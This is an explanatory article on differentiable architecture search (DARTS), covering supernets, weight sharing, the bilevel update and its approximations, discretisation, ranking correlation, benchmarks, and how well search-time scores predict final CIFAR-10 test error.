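# Differentiable architecture search (DARTS): how it chooses networks, and how far its search scores predict test accuracy

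## What is architecture search, and which scores does it produce?

Neural architecture search is the automatic design of neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "frog", through a series of mathematical operations. Experts long chose these operations and how to connect them by hand, with a lot of trial and error. Architecture search uses an algorithm to make these choices. One well-known method is differentiable architecture search, or DARTS. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) showed that gradient descent, the procedure that ordinarily trains a network, can also choose its operations. The resulting image classifiers roughly matched the best of their day with about a thousandth of the computation. Any such search produces several accuracy figures before it produces a finished network, and researchers disagree about whether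 the early figures predict how well the finished network will perform.

A network's architecture is its choice of operations and connections. An operation might be a 3×3 convolution, which slides a small grid of numbers across the image to pick out local patterns. It might also be max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, or a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. The numbers in a convolution's grid are its weights, which are adjusted by training and are not part of the architecture.

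Only a trained network has an accuracy, so the "accuracy of an architecture" means the accuracy it reaches when trained with a particular recipe. The recipe can affect the result considerably. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) trained one architecture, NASNet-A, with two recipes. It misclassified 3.41% of the test images with one recipe and 2.65% when the recipe also blanked out patches of the training images. Chance also affects the result, though less. Over ten training runs of their best architecture, Liu and colleagues found a mean error of 2.76% with a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points.

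### The three parts of a search

The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2019) introduced the usual division of a search method into three parts: a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance.

The search space is the set of architectures that the search may return. Most work around DARTS uses a space built from cells. A cell is a small graph of operations, and a full network is a stack of copies of it, each with its own weights. Zoph and colleagues took the idea from hand-designed networks, which tend to repeat the same motif. They searched for two cells, one that keeps the image at its current size and one that halves its height and width. Searching for a cell is much easier than searching for a whole network, and a cell found on small images can go into a deeper stack for large ones. The DARTS space is still large, with about 10<sup>18</sup>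 architectures by Liu and colleagues' count. The drawback of a well-chosen space is that its designers have already made many of the decisions, so the search is less likely to find anything they would not have thought of.

The search strategy is the rule for moving through that space. With reinforcement learning, a controller network proposes architectures and receives a reward for those that score well. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of architectures, makes small random changes to the good ones and tests the results. DARTS uses gradient descent instead.

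Performance estimation supplies the score on which the strategy acts. The obvious method is to train each candidate fully and measure its accuracy on images that it has not seen. A later survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2023), *Neural Architecture Search*, writes the whole task as

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_w \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

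Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the search space, $a$ is one architecture and $w$ is its weights. $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's predictions get worse. The right-hand condition sets the weights of each architecture to those that give the lowest loss on the training images. The left-hand part selects the architecture that, with those weights, has the lowest loss on a different set of images, the validation images. Every architecture that the search considers therefore requires a complete training run.

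### Training, validation and test images

The two losses in that formula are calculated on different images. CIFAR-10, the standard dataset in this field, has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. It has no official validation set, so researchers take one from the training images. Zoph and colleagues set aside 5,000. DARTS sets aside half, 25,000, and uses them to update the numbers that determine which operations are kept.

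Training images are used to fit the weights, and validation images are used to choose between architectures. Choosing on the training images would favour whichever network had best memorised them. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) give this reason for computing the search's reward on validation images in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*. Test images are used only to measure the winning network after all choices have been made.

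The winner's validation accuracy tends to overstate how well it will do on new images, because the search used that same score to choose it. Suppose two networks would each get 94% of all such images right in the long run. On 5,000 validation images, each should get about 4,700 right, give or take 17 or so by chance. If one gets 4,715 and the other 4,690, the search keeps the first and its validation accuracy is 94.3%. The extra 0.3 points are luck, so there is no reason to expect them again on new images.

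This upward error is called selection bias. A test score is also noisy (by about a quarter of a point on 10,000 images at this level of accuracy), but it is as likely to be too low as too high, whereas a score used to make a choice tends to be too high. A test set gives unbiased scores only if nobody uses it to choose anything. If a researcher compares two architectures on the test images and keeps the better one, those images have become validation images. Liu and colleagues state that they never used the test set to search for or select an architecture.

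### Why search was expensive, and how weight sharing made it cheap

Early searches followed the formula fairly closely, but cut the inner training short. The search behind NASNet trained 20,000 candidates for 20 epochs each (an epoch is one pass through the training images), then trained the best 250 to convergence. Zoph and colleagues report using 500 graphics processors (GPUs) for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. (Their footnote gives 2,000 GPU-hours, evidently a slip, and their appendix lists 450 GPUs, which would give 1,800 GPU-days.) Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used evolution to find the network AmoebaNet. They also trained 20,000 candidates, for 25 epochs each, using 450 GPUs for about seven days, or about 3,150 GPU-days.

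Dividing the total search time by the 20,000 candidates gives only two and a half to four GPU-hours for each. Training every candidate fully would have been impractical. Liu and colleagues' final training run takes 1.5 days on a single GPU, so 20,000 runs of that length would take 30,000 GPU-days.

Pham and colleagues pointed out that a search of this type is wasteful because it trains a network for hours, records one number and throws all the weights away. Their alternative, ENAS, treats every architecture in the search space as part of one large graph. Each operation in the graph has a single set of weights, shared by every architecture that includes it. This is called weight sharing, and the large network that contains all the candidate operations is called the supernet. Their searches took less than 16 hours on one GPU, which cut the computation more than a thousandfold. The network that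 ENAS found on CIFAR-10 had a test error of 2.89%, compared with 2.65% for NASNet-A.

*Understanding and Simplifying One-Shot Architecture Search* (Bender, Kindermans and colleagues, 2018) gives the simplest example. Suppose that one position in a network could hold a 3×3 convolution, a 5×5 convolution or max pooling. A single network, called a supernet, can be trained with all three operations and their outputs added together, instead of training three separate networks. The 5×5 convolution is then tested by setting the other two outputs to zero and measuring the accuracy. This saves little with one position, but with ten positions a supernet of 30 operations provides the weights for all 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, ways to pick one operation per position. Once Bender and colleagues had trained their supernet, scoring an architecture took about 15 seconds, and scoring 20,000 of them took about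 80 GPU-hours.

DARTS belongs to this family. The more accurate of its two versions took a total of four GPU-days to run the CIFAR-10 search four times. DARTS doesn't fit neatly into the three-part scheme, because its search strategy and performance estimate are not separate steps. White and colleagues note that this is true of supernet methods in general.

Weight sharing replaces the $w^*(a)$ in the formula with shared weights, which are a compromise among a vast number of architectures and not the best weights for any particular one. Supernet methods therefore assume that architectures rank in roughly the same order with shared weights as they would after separate training. White and colleagues list published evidence for and against this assumption.

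### Four scores

A search with a supernet can produce four different accuracies. They come in this order:

| Score | What is running | Source of the weights | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supernet validation accuracy | The whole supernet, with every candidate operation active | The search | Validation |
| Shared-weight accuracy | One architecture, cut out of the supernet | The search, with no retraining | Validation |
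| Short-retraining accuracy | One architecture on its own | New training from scratch, for a reduced number of epochs | Validation |
| Final test accuracy | One architecture on its own, often in an enlarged version | New training from scratch, in full | Test |

Supernet validation accuracy differs from the other scores because it measures the blend of all the architectures the search could return, rather than any one of them. The search produces a single architecture only at discretisation, which keeps one operation per retained connection and deletes the rest.

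Bender and colleagues ranked their 20,000 candidates by shared-weight accuracy. The standard DARTS procedure instead picks operations by the size of the numbers that control the blend. Liu and colleagues mention a selection rule based on the shared weights only as an idea for later work.

Short-retraining accuracy was in use before weight sharing, and the NASNet and AmoebaNet searches consisted almost entirely of measuring it. DARTS uses it after the search. Liu and colleagues ran the search four times, trained each resulting cell from scratch for 100 epochs, and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. For the final score, they built a larger network from that cell, trained it from scratch for 600 epochs, and measured its accuracy on the test images. Papers usually report this as test error, which is 100% minus the accuracy.

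The four scores are not on a common scale. In Bender and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, shared-weight accuracies ranged from 30% to 90%, while architectures from the same sample all reached between 92.0% and 94.5% when retrained separately for about 28 epochs. An architecture may score 60% with shared weights just because it lacks an operation that the supernet had come to depend on, and separate training would let it do without that operation. Elsken and colleagues point out that an estimate can be far too low and still be useful for search, provided that it ranks the architectures correctly.

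### Measuring agreement between rankings

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Take three invented architectures, A, B and C, with final test accuracies of 97.3%, 97.0% and 96.2%, so that the true order is A, B, C. Their shared-weight accuracies are 85%, 60% and 72%, which gives the order A, C, B. Now go through the pairs. Both rankings put A above B, and both put A above C. They disagree about B and C. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the number of pairs:

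$$\tau = \frac{2 - 1}{3} \approx 0.33$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs on which the rankings agree is (1 + τ)/2, so a tau of 0.5 means that three in four pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

Tau counts every pair of architectures equally. Swapping the two worst lowers tau as much as swapping the two best, although the order at the bottom doesn't matter when a search returns only one architecture. Tau also ignores the size of the accuracy gap, so misordering two architectures that differ by a hundredth of a point lowers it as much as misordering two that are far apart.

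Calculating tau for a search score requires the separately trained accuracy of many architectures, and weight sharing was meant to avoid that training. Tabular benchmarks solve this problem by listing results for every architecture in a search space, all trained in advance with one fixed recipe, so anyone can look up an accuracy instead of training the network. The earliest, NAS-Bench-101 from 2019, covers 423,624 architectures on CIFAR-10. According to *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), the benchmark's makers trained each architecture three times at each of four lengths (4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs), which comes to just over five million training runs.

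Supernet methods cannot run on all of NAS-Bench-101 because its cells vary in their number of nodes, but later researchers defined three subsets where they can. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) describes a smaller table that suits DARTS better. Its cell has four nodes joined by six connections, and each connection takes one of five operations, which makes 5<sup>6</sup>, or 15,625, architectures. Many of these are equivalent because the operations include "no connection" and the skip connection. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) reports that 6,466 are distinct.

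The DARTS space has 10<sup>18</sup> architectures, too many to train and tabulate. The nearest substitute is a surrogate benchmark, NAS-Bench-301, which trained about 60,000 of them and fitted a model to predict the accuracy of the others. The "final" accuracy in any of these tables is the accuracy under that table's own training recipe. In NAS-Bench-101, for example, the longest training run is 108 epochs, about as long as the short retraining in DARTS.

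## How does DARTS choose an architecture?

DARTS searches with a supernet in which every connection applies all the candidate operations and takes a weighted sum of their outputs. Gradient descent adjusts these mixing weights to reduce the loss on the half of the training data held out for validation. When the search ends, the operations with the largest mixing weights form the architecture.

### The cell and the number of architectures

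A DARTS cell is a graph of seven nodes. Each node holds a feature map, a grid of numbers that the network has computed from the image. An arrow between two nodes, called an edge, stands for an operation. Two nodes are inputs and hold the outputs of the two preceding cells. Four are intermediate nodes. Each of these receives an edge from each input and each earlier intermediate node, and adds up the results. The intermediate nodes therefore have two, three, four and five incoming edges, 14 in total. The last node is the output, which stacks the four intermediate feature maps into one.

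Every edge has the same eight candidates:

- 3×3 and 5×5 separable convolutions, which save computation by filtering each layer of the feature map on its own before mixing the layers
- 3×3 and 5×5 dilated separable convolutions, which leave gaps between the points they sample and so cover a wider area
- 3×3 max pooling and 3×3 average pooling
- the skip connection
- "zero", which outputs only zeros and so amounts to having no connection

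Liu and colleagues search for two types of cell at once, a "normal" cell that preserves the size of its input and a "reduction" cell that halves it. Their supernet is a stack of six normal cells and two reduction cells, with the reduction cells a third and two thirds of the way through. Cells of the same type share architecture parameters, but each cell has its own network weights. Each cell type has 112 architecture parameters, eight for each of its 14 edges, so the search adjusts 224 in total, along with more than a million network weights.

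A finished cell is sparser than the one in the supernet. Each intermediate node keeps only two incoming edges, and each of those keeps one of the seven non-zero operations. There is one way to choose two edges out of two, three ways to choose two out of three, six out of four and ten out of five, so the number of possible cells is

$$1 \times 3 \times 6 \times 10 \times 7^8 = 180 \times 5{,}764{,}801 \approx 1.04 \times 10^9$$

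Any normal cell can go with any reduction cell, which gives about 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> architectures. This count slightly overstates the variety because it includes cells that are the same graph with the nodes in a different order. The supernet covers a larger space before the final cut. With eight options on each of the 14 edges, there are 8<sup>14</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>12</sup>, configurations per cell and roughly 10<sup>25</sup> for the pair.

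### Mixing the operations

Gradient descent works by making small changes to numbers, and an edge that must hold either max pooling or a convolution has nothing to change by a small amount. Liu and colleagues get around this with a continuous relaxation, which means that they let each edge hold a weighted average of all its candidates. With the eight operations on an edge numbered from 1 to 8, the output of the edge is

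$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} p_k \, o_k(x), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{\alpha_k}}{e^{\alpha_1} + e^{\alpha_2} + \dots + e^{\alpha_8}}$$

Here $x$ is the feature map at the start of the edge, $o_k(x)$ is the result of applying operation $k$ to it, and $\alpha_k$ is the architecture parameter for that operation on that edge. The formula for $p$ is the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1.

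The paper starts every α at zero. (A copy of the DARTS code, *model search*, uses tiny random numbers instead.) With every α at zero, each of the eight operations on an edge has a share of 1/8, or 0.125. If one α rises to 1 while the others stay at zero, its share becomes 0.28 and the other seven drop to about 0.10 each. An operation's share can grow only if the combined share of the others on its edge shrinks.

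Differentiating the mixture shows what moves an architecture parameter:

$$\frac{\partial \bar{o}(x)}{\partial \alpha_k} = p_k \, \bigl(o_k(x) - \bar{o}(x)\bigr)$$

Raising an operation's α shifts the blended output towards that operation's output. Gradient descent raises α if this shift would lower the validation loss, and lowers it otherwise. Each update therefore reflects the effect of slightly increasing one operation's weight while the other seven are still running, not how well the network would perform with that operation alone. Researchers dispute how well the final α values predict that performance.

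The convolutions include batch normalisation, a step that brings values to a standard average and spread and usually has a trainable scale. Liu and colleagues turn that scale off during the search. Otherwise, an operation could make up for a small share by producing larger numbers, and the shares would mean little.

### Two nested problems

The supernet now has two sets of numbers to train, α and w. DARTS fits them to different images:

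$$\min_{\alpha} \; \mathcal{L}_{val}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \operatorname{argmin}_w \, \mathcal{L}_{train}(w, \alpha)$$

This has the same form as the general formula for architecture search, but α describes a blend instead of a single architecture, and $w^*(\alpha)$ is the best set of weights for that blend. Even an exact solution would give only the blend with the lowest validation loss.

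Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, because one minimisation sits inside another. Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, explain the idea with a manufacturer and a retailer. The manufacturer sets a wholesale price, and the retailer then orders whatever quantity brings the retailer the most profit. A sensible manufacturer therefore considers how the order will change with the price. In DARTS, α corresponds to the price and w to the order. Changing α alters the validation loss directly, and also indirectly, by altering the weights that training would arrive at.

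Shukla and colleagues also point out that a bilevel problem is not fully defined if the inner problem has several equally good solutions, since the outer result may depend on which one is used. This applies to neural networks, whose training loss usually has many minima. DARTS has no rule for choosing among them and uses whatever weights its training reaches.

Training the supernet to convergence after every small change to α would take far too much computation. Liu and colleagues instead take one step on α with a batch of 64 images from the validation half, then one step on w with a batch of 64 from the training half, and repeat this about 19,500 times.

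### One training step in place of many

An update to α needs some estimate of how the trained weights would respond. Liu and colleagues estimate $w^*(\alpha)$ by taking a single training step from the current weights:

$$w' = w - \xi \, \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{train}(w, \alpha)$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each number in the subscript, and ξ is the size of the step. Since $w'$ depends on α, the chain rule gives the gradient for α two terms:

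$$\nabla_\alpha \mathcal{L}_{val}(w', \alpha) \; - \; \xi \, M v$$

The left-hand term is the direct effect of the blend on the validation loss, with the weights held fixed. The right-hand term corrects for how the weights respond when the blend changes. Here $v$ is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the weights, taken at $w'$. $M$ is a table of second derivatives showing how the training gradient of each weight changes with each architecture parameter. With 224 architecture parameters and more than a million weights, the table has over 200 million entries.

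Fortunately, DARTS needs only the product of this table with one vector, the validation gradient $v$. It can estimate the product by moving the weights slightly in both directions along that vector, to $w^+$ and $w^-$, and comparing two gradients:

$$M v \approx \frac{g(w^+) - g(w^-)}{2\epsilon}, \qquad w^\pm = w \pm \epsilon v$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to α, calculated with the weights in the brackets. This is a finite-difference estimate, like estimating the slope of a hill from the heights of two nearby points. Liu and colleagues set ε to 0.01 divided by the length of the validation gradient, so the weights always move a distance of 0.01 each way. With this estimate, the amount of computation grows with the number of architecture parameters plus the number of weights, instead of with their product.

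One full round of the search goes as follows:

1. Take a trial training step from w to reach $w'$.
2. Calculate the validation loss with $w'$, along with its gradients for α and for $w'$.
3. Calculate the gradient of the training loss for α at $w^+$ and at $w^-$, and take the difference.
4. Combine the two terms and update α.
5. Throw $w'$ away, go back to w, and take a real training step with the new α.

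Liu and colleagues call this the second-order version because it uses second derivatives. Their first-order version sets ξ to zero, so $w'$ equals w and the correction disappears. That leaves $\nabla_\alpha \mathcal{L}_{val}(w, \alpha)$, which would be the right gradient if the current weights were already the best ones and did not change with α. Each round then takes two gradient calculations instead of five, which is consistent with the reported search times for four runs of 1.5 GPU-days for the first-order version and 4 for the second-order version.

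### A toy problem

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which α and w are single numbers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{val} = \alpha w - 2\alpha + 1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{train} = (w - \alpha)^2$$

The training loss is lowest when w equals α, so $w^*(\alpha) = \alpha$. Putting this into the validation loss gives $\alpha^2 - 2\alpha + 1 = (\alpha - 1)^2$. The correct answer is therefore α = 1, where the validation loss is 0.

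The condition on w excludes some points with a low validation loss. Liu and colleagues start their demonstration at α = 2 and w = −2, where the validation loss is −7. That is much lower than 0, but the point is not a valid solution because training would never leave w at −2 when α is 2.

The approximate method follows this gradient for α:

$$(w' - 2) + 2\xi\alpha, \qquad w' = w - 2\xi(w - \alpha)$$

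It comes to rest when neither number changes any more. The training step on w stops when w = α, and at that point $w'$ equals α too. The gradient for α is then $\alpha - 2 + 2\xi\alpha$, which is zero when

$$\alpha = \frac{2}{1 + 2\xi}$$

| Step size ξ | Final α | Validation loss there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first-order) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.025 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

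The first-order version stops at 2 because it leaves out how w responds to α. With w fixed, the slope with respect to α is $w - 2$, which is zero only when w is 2. A step size of 0.5 gives the right answer, and a larger one overshoots.

### How good is the correction?

The value 0.5 is special because of the curvature of the training loss. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) gives both the exact gradient for α and the DARTS version. Where DARTS has ξ, the exact formula has the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. In the toy problem, the Hessian is the single number 2, so its inverse is 0.5.

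A real network's Hessian has more than a million rows and columns, and DARTS replaces its inverse with one number, ξ. Liu and colleagues suggest setting ξ to the learning rate of the network weights, which starts at 0.025 and falls to zero over the search. A value of 0.025 is right for directions with curvature 40 and too small for flatter ones. As ξ falls, the correction fades, and by the end of the search the second-order version is almost the same as the first-order one.

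Zhang, Su and colleagues (2021), in *iDARTS*, show where the DARTS formula sits among better approximations. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ is equal to an infinite sum, provided that the step size is small enough:

$$H^{-1} = \xi \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (I - \xi H)^k$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. DARTS keeps only the $k = 0$ term. In the toy problem with ξ = 0.1, the terms are 0.1, 0.08, 0.064 and so on, and sum to the correct 0.5, so DARTS uses a fifth of the correction it should. Zhang and colleagues keep more terms and prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor with each one. Their proof assumes that the training loss is bowl-shaped around $w^*$, with a single lowest point, which is at best roughly true of a neural network.

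The DARTS paper is also wrong about when the correction matters. Liu and colleagues say that their formula reduces to the first-order gradient if w is already optimal, because the trial step then has zero length. Bi, Hu and colleagues (2019) point out the mistake in *Stabilizing DARTS with Amended Gradient Estimation on Architectural Parameters*. A change in α would still move the optimal w, and the correction accounts for that movement. In the toy problem, the correction is 2ξα even when w = α.

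Bi and colleagues give an example in which leaving out the correction reverses the gradient. The loss is $(wx - \alpha)^2$, with one training image $x = 1$ and one validation image $x = 2$. Training gives $w = \alpha$, so the validation loss is $(2\alpha - \alpha)^2 = \alpha^2$. Its slope is $2\alpha$, and the best α is 0. The first-order gradient is instead $-2\alpha$, so gradient descent drives α away from 0 and the validation loss grows without limit. The DARTS correction adds $8\xi\alpha$, so the gradient has the correct sign only if ξ is above 0.25, ten times the largest value DARTS uses.

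These constructed problems have only one weight, and they don't show how often the gradient points the wrong way in a real search. Bi and colleagues offer some evidence from a typical search on CIFAR-10. The first-order version reached a supernet validation accuracy of about 90.5%, and adding the DARTS correction lowered it. Their own correction, which uses a small multiple of the Hessian in place of its inverse, raised the accuracy to 91.5%. They argue that their correction never points more than 90 degrees away from the true one, although they say one step of the proof holds only "in most cases".

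Liu and colleagues know of no guarantee that the alternating updates converge, but say that with a suitable ξ the method reaches a fixed point in practice. Bi and colleagues disagree, because when they ran the search for 200 epochs, the shares kept changing well past the usual stopping point of 50.

Both versions of the update remain in use, along with simpler ones. *Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the bilevel objective and the one-step correction. *DASH* (2026) drops the inner problem by freezing the network weights and training only the architecture parameters. For each layer, it chooses between two kinds of attention, the operation a transformer network uses to relate the parts of its input to each other. The researchers froze the weights because training them during the search showed no consistent benefit in pilot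 runs.

### From a blend to one architecture

After the last update, every edge still holds a mixture of eight operations. DARTS then uses a fixed rule, called discretisation, to reduce these mixtures to a single architecture. The strength of an operation is its softmax weight. For each intermediate node, DARTS finds the strongest operation on each incoming edge, excluding the zero operation, and ranks the edges by the strength of that operation. It keeps only the top two edges, each with its selected operation.

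The following example uses invented values for the second intermediate node, which has three incoming edges. Each entry gives α and then the share.

| Operation | From input A | From input B | From node 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 separable convolution | 1.46 → **0.30** | 0 → 0.11 | 0 → 0.06 |
| 5×5 separable convolution | 1.39 → 0.28 | 0 → 0.11 | 0 → 0.06 |
| 5×5 dilated convolution | 0 → 0.07 | 0.70 → **0.22** | 0 → 0.06 |
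| Max pooling | 0 → 0.07 | 0 → 0.11 | 1.20 → **0.20** |
| Each of the other three non-zero operations | 0 → 0.07 | 0 → 0.11 | 0 → 0.06 |
| Zero | 0 → 0.07 | 0 → 0.11 | 2.00 → 0.44 |

The strongest non-zero operations on the edges from input A, input B and node 1 have shares of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20, so the node keeps the first two edges and drops the third. On the edge from input A, the share of the 3×3 convolution rises from 0.30 to 1, and the share of the 5×5 convolution falls from 0.28 to 0. The 5×5 convolution is removed even though its share was larger than that of the operation kept from input B, because the two kept operations must come from different nodes.

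DARTS sometimes chooses between operations with nearly equal shares. *Fair DARTS* (Chu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) reports four DARTS searches on CIFAR-10, in which the largest share at the end of a search was only about 0.3. It lists the seven shares on one edge as 0.174, 0.170, 0.176, 0.112, 0.116, 0.132 and 0.118. DARTS would pick the operation with 0.176 over the one with 0.174.

The relaxation relies on each edge ending up close to a single operation, so that deleting the others changes little, but nothing in the objective encourages this. *Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* (2020) points out that the deleted operations' shares of the mix need not be small. In one of its tests, discretising a supernet while keeping its trained weights reduced accuracy from 87.87% to 10.34%, about the level of random guessing.

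Liu and colleagues foresaw a mismatch between the blend and the final architecture, and suggested lowering the softmax temperature during the search. This divides every α by a number τ that gradually shrinks, which exaggerates the differences between the shares. The 2026 work on prompt fusion uses this method. On the edge from input A in the example, τ = 0.1 would turn shares of 0.30 and 0.28 into 0.67 and 0.33, and τ = 0.02 would turn them into 0.97 and 0.03. The blend is then close to a single operation before the cut, but lowering the temperature doesn't show whether the original lead of 0.07 in α was meaningful.

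### Why "zero" cannot win

In the example, zero has the largest share on the edge from node 1, but the rule would not select it even if that edge were kept. Liu and colleagues give two reasons for excluding zero. One is that earlier cell-based methods had exactly two non-zero inputs per node, so comparing them with a cell that had fewer would not be fair.

The other is that the search doesn't determine how large the share of zero should be. If zero's share rises from 0 to 0.5 on every edge into a node, the shares of all the other operations halve, and so does the sum at the node. Batch normalisation later in the network brings the values back to their standard spread, so the classification and the validation loss stay the same.

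This argument works when the share of the zero operation rises equally on all the edges into a node. If it rises on only one edge, that edge contributes less than the others, and batch normalisation cannot undo the difference. The share of zero may then indicate which connections the blend depends on.

The zero operation cannot be chosen, but it still affects the outcome because the softmax includes it. If the shares in the example covered only the seven non-zero operations, the leading operations on the three edges would have 0.32, 0.25 and 0.36. The edge from node 1 would come first, and the edge from input B would drop out. The effect can become extreme in long searches. In the 200-epoch runs by Bi and colleagues, zero reached a share of 0.95 on most edges of the normal cell, so the ranking depended on how the other seven operations split the remaining 0.05.

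Unlike DARTS, NAS-Bench-201 allows a finished cell to contain the zero operation, as *L2NAS* (2021) notes, so a search there can leave out a connection. DARTS always keeps eight of the 14 edges, however large the shares of zero are.

DARTS has no separate parameter for each edge, so it scores an edge by its strongest operation. An edge with one strong operation therefore ranks above an edge with several moderately useful ones, even if the second contributes more in total. *MIDAS* (Subbotko, 2026) avoids this by scoring pairs of edges and operations during the search, because a finished node will have exactly two inputs.

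### No architecture is scored during the search

While adjusting α, DARTS calculates every validation loss on the whole blend of candidates. It does not train candidates separately, as the NASNet search did, or score them one by one with shared weights. The final architecture runs on its own only after discretisation.

Liu and colleagues plot the accuracy of discrete architectures over the course of a search. They took the architectures that the α values implied at various points and trained each one from scratch for 100 epochs. The results did not affect α. If two operations on an edge finish with weights of 0.30 and 0.28, the search has never compared a network that has only the first with one that has only the second.

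## How is a DARTS result produced and reported?

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide the route from a DARTS search to a published test error into three stages, which look like this on CIFAR-10:

| | Search | Selection | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Supernet with 8 cells and 16 channels | One architecture with 20 cells and 36 channels | One architecture with 20 cells and 36 channels |
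| Runs | 4, with different random seeds | 4, one for each search | 10, all with the chosen cell |
| Epochs | 50 | 100 | 600 |
| Training images | 25,000 for w and 25,000 for α | The training half | All 50,000 |
| Images for the score | The validation half | The validation half | The 10,000 test images |
| Typical accuracy | 88–90% | About 92% | 97.24% |

A channel is one layer of a feature map. The table gives the number of channels at the start of the network. A random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images.

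The accuracies in the last row come from three sources. *Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* reports the 88%, which is the supernet's accuracy before discretisation. A reimplementation of Liu and colleagues' search, hosted on the Chinese platform OpenI, ended at 89.6% with one seed and 89.7% with another. The 92% comes from a rerun by Li and Talwalkar, who measured it on the test images.

### Choosing one cell from four searches

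The search network is small because a supernet has to hold the outputs of all the candidate operations in memory at once. Liu and colleagues chose 8 cells and 16 channels so that it would fit on a single GPU. The final network runs only the operations that discretisation kept, so it can be much larger. The search therefore optimises a cell for a shallower and narrower network than the one it ends up in. Liu and colleagues also tried searching with a deeper supernet, but the resulting cell did slightly worse. They suggest this may be because the number of channels differed even more from the final network's, or because a deeper supernet may need different training settings.

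Searches with different seeds end with different cells. In *Differentiable Architecture Search*, the page that accompanies their code, Liu, Simonyan and Yang tell users to compare the cells by retraining each one briefly. Comparing the supernet's validation accuracy would take the least computation, since it is already available when the search ends, but they warn that validation performance during the search "does not indicate the final performance of the architecture".

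An experiment by Bi and colleagues shows one reason for the warning. They took a supernet with a validation error of 12.8%, fixed its α values and retrained it without deleting any operations, after which its test error was 7.4%. Much of the gap between search accuracy and final accuracy can therefore come from how the network is trained, regardless of which operations are kept.

Subbotko ran the MIDAS search with four seeds in the DARTS space and retrained only the cell from the supernet with the best validation accuracy. This saves the computation needed for the selection stage, but it relies on the score that Liu and colleagues warn against.

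### The final training recipe

For the final evaluation, Liu and colleagues start again from random weights and make three additions to ordinary training:

- Cutout blanks out a square of each training image, 16 pixels on a side, so that the network cannot rely on any one part of the picture.
- Path dropout switches off randomly chosen operations during training, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them.
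- An auxiliary tower is a small extra classifier attached partway through the network. Its loss counts 0.4 times as much as the main loss and gives the earlier cells a more direct training signal.

Later work still uses this recipe. *LESS* (Gandhi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs an evolutionary search in the DARTS space, but its final network still has 20 cells and 36 channels and is trained for 600 epochs with the same three additions.

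Such additions can change the result more than the search does. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space with several recipes. The simplest recipe had 600 epochs and no additions. The most elaborate had all three additions, automatically chosen image distortions, 1,500 epochs and 50 channels. Accuracy differed by more than 3 percentage points between the two. By comparison, none of the eight search methods they tested on CIFAR-10 improved on random architectures by more than 0.69 points. With the most elaborate recipe, the best of the eight random architectures reached 98.15%, almost a point above the published DARTS accuracy.

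Differences in training recipes make it hard to compare test errors across papers. Liu and colleagues partly dealt with this by training two cells from other methods with the DARTS recipe. NASNet-A's error rose from the published 2.65% to 2.83%, and AmoebaNet-A's fell from 3.34% to 3.12%. These shifts of about 0.2 percentage points are as large as many of the differences between search methods.

### The published results

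The table below gives the CIFAR-10 results and Li and Talwalkar's breakdown of the compute used, in GPU-days. The ENAS row comes from a rerun by Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Test error | Search | Selection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, second-order | 2.76 ± 0.09% | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| DARTS, first-order | 3.00 ± 0.14% | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Random baseline | 3.29 ± 0.15% | – | – | 4 |
| ENAS | 2.91% | 4 | 2 | 6 |

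The second-order version misclassifies an average of 276 of 10,000 test images, the first-order version 300 and the random baseline 329. For the baseline, Liu and colleagues drew 24 architectures at random and spent about four GPU-hours on each, for a total of 4 GPU-days, the same as the second-order search. The gap shrank when later researchers tested DARTS against stronger random baselines.

Some papers cite different figures because the DARTS paper was revised. An earlier version gives an average error of 2.83 ± 0.06% over four training runs for the second-order method, and 3.49% for a random architecture. The second-order network had 3.4 million weights in that version and 3.3 million in the later one, so the two versions probably report averages for different cells.

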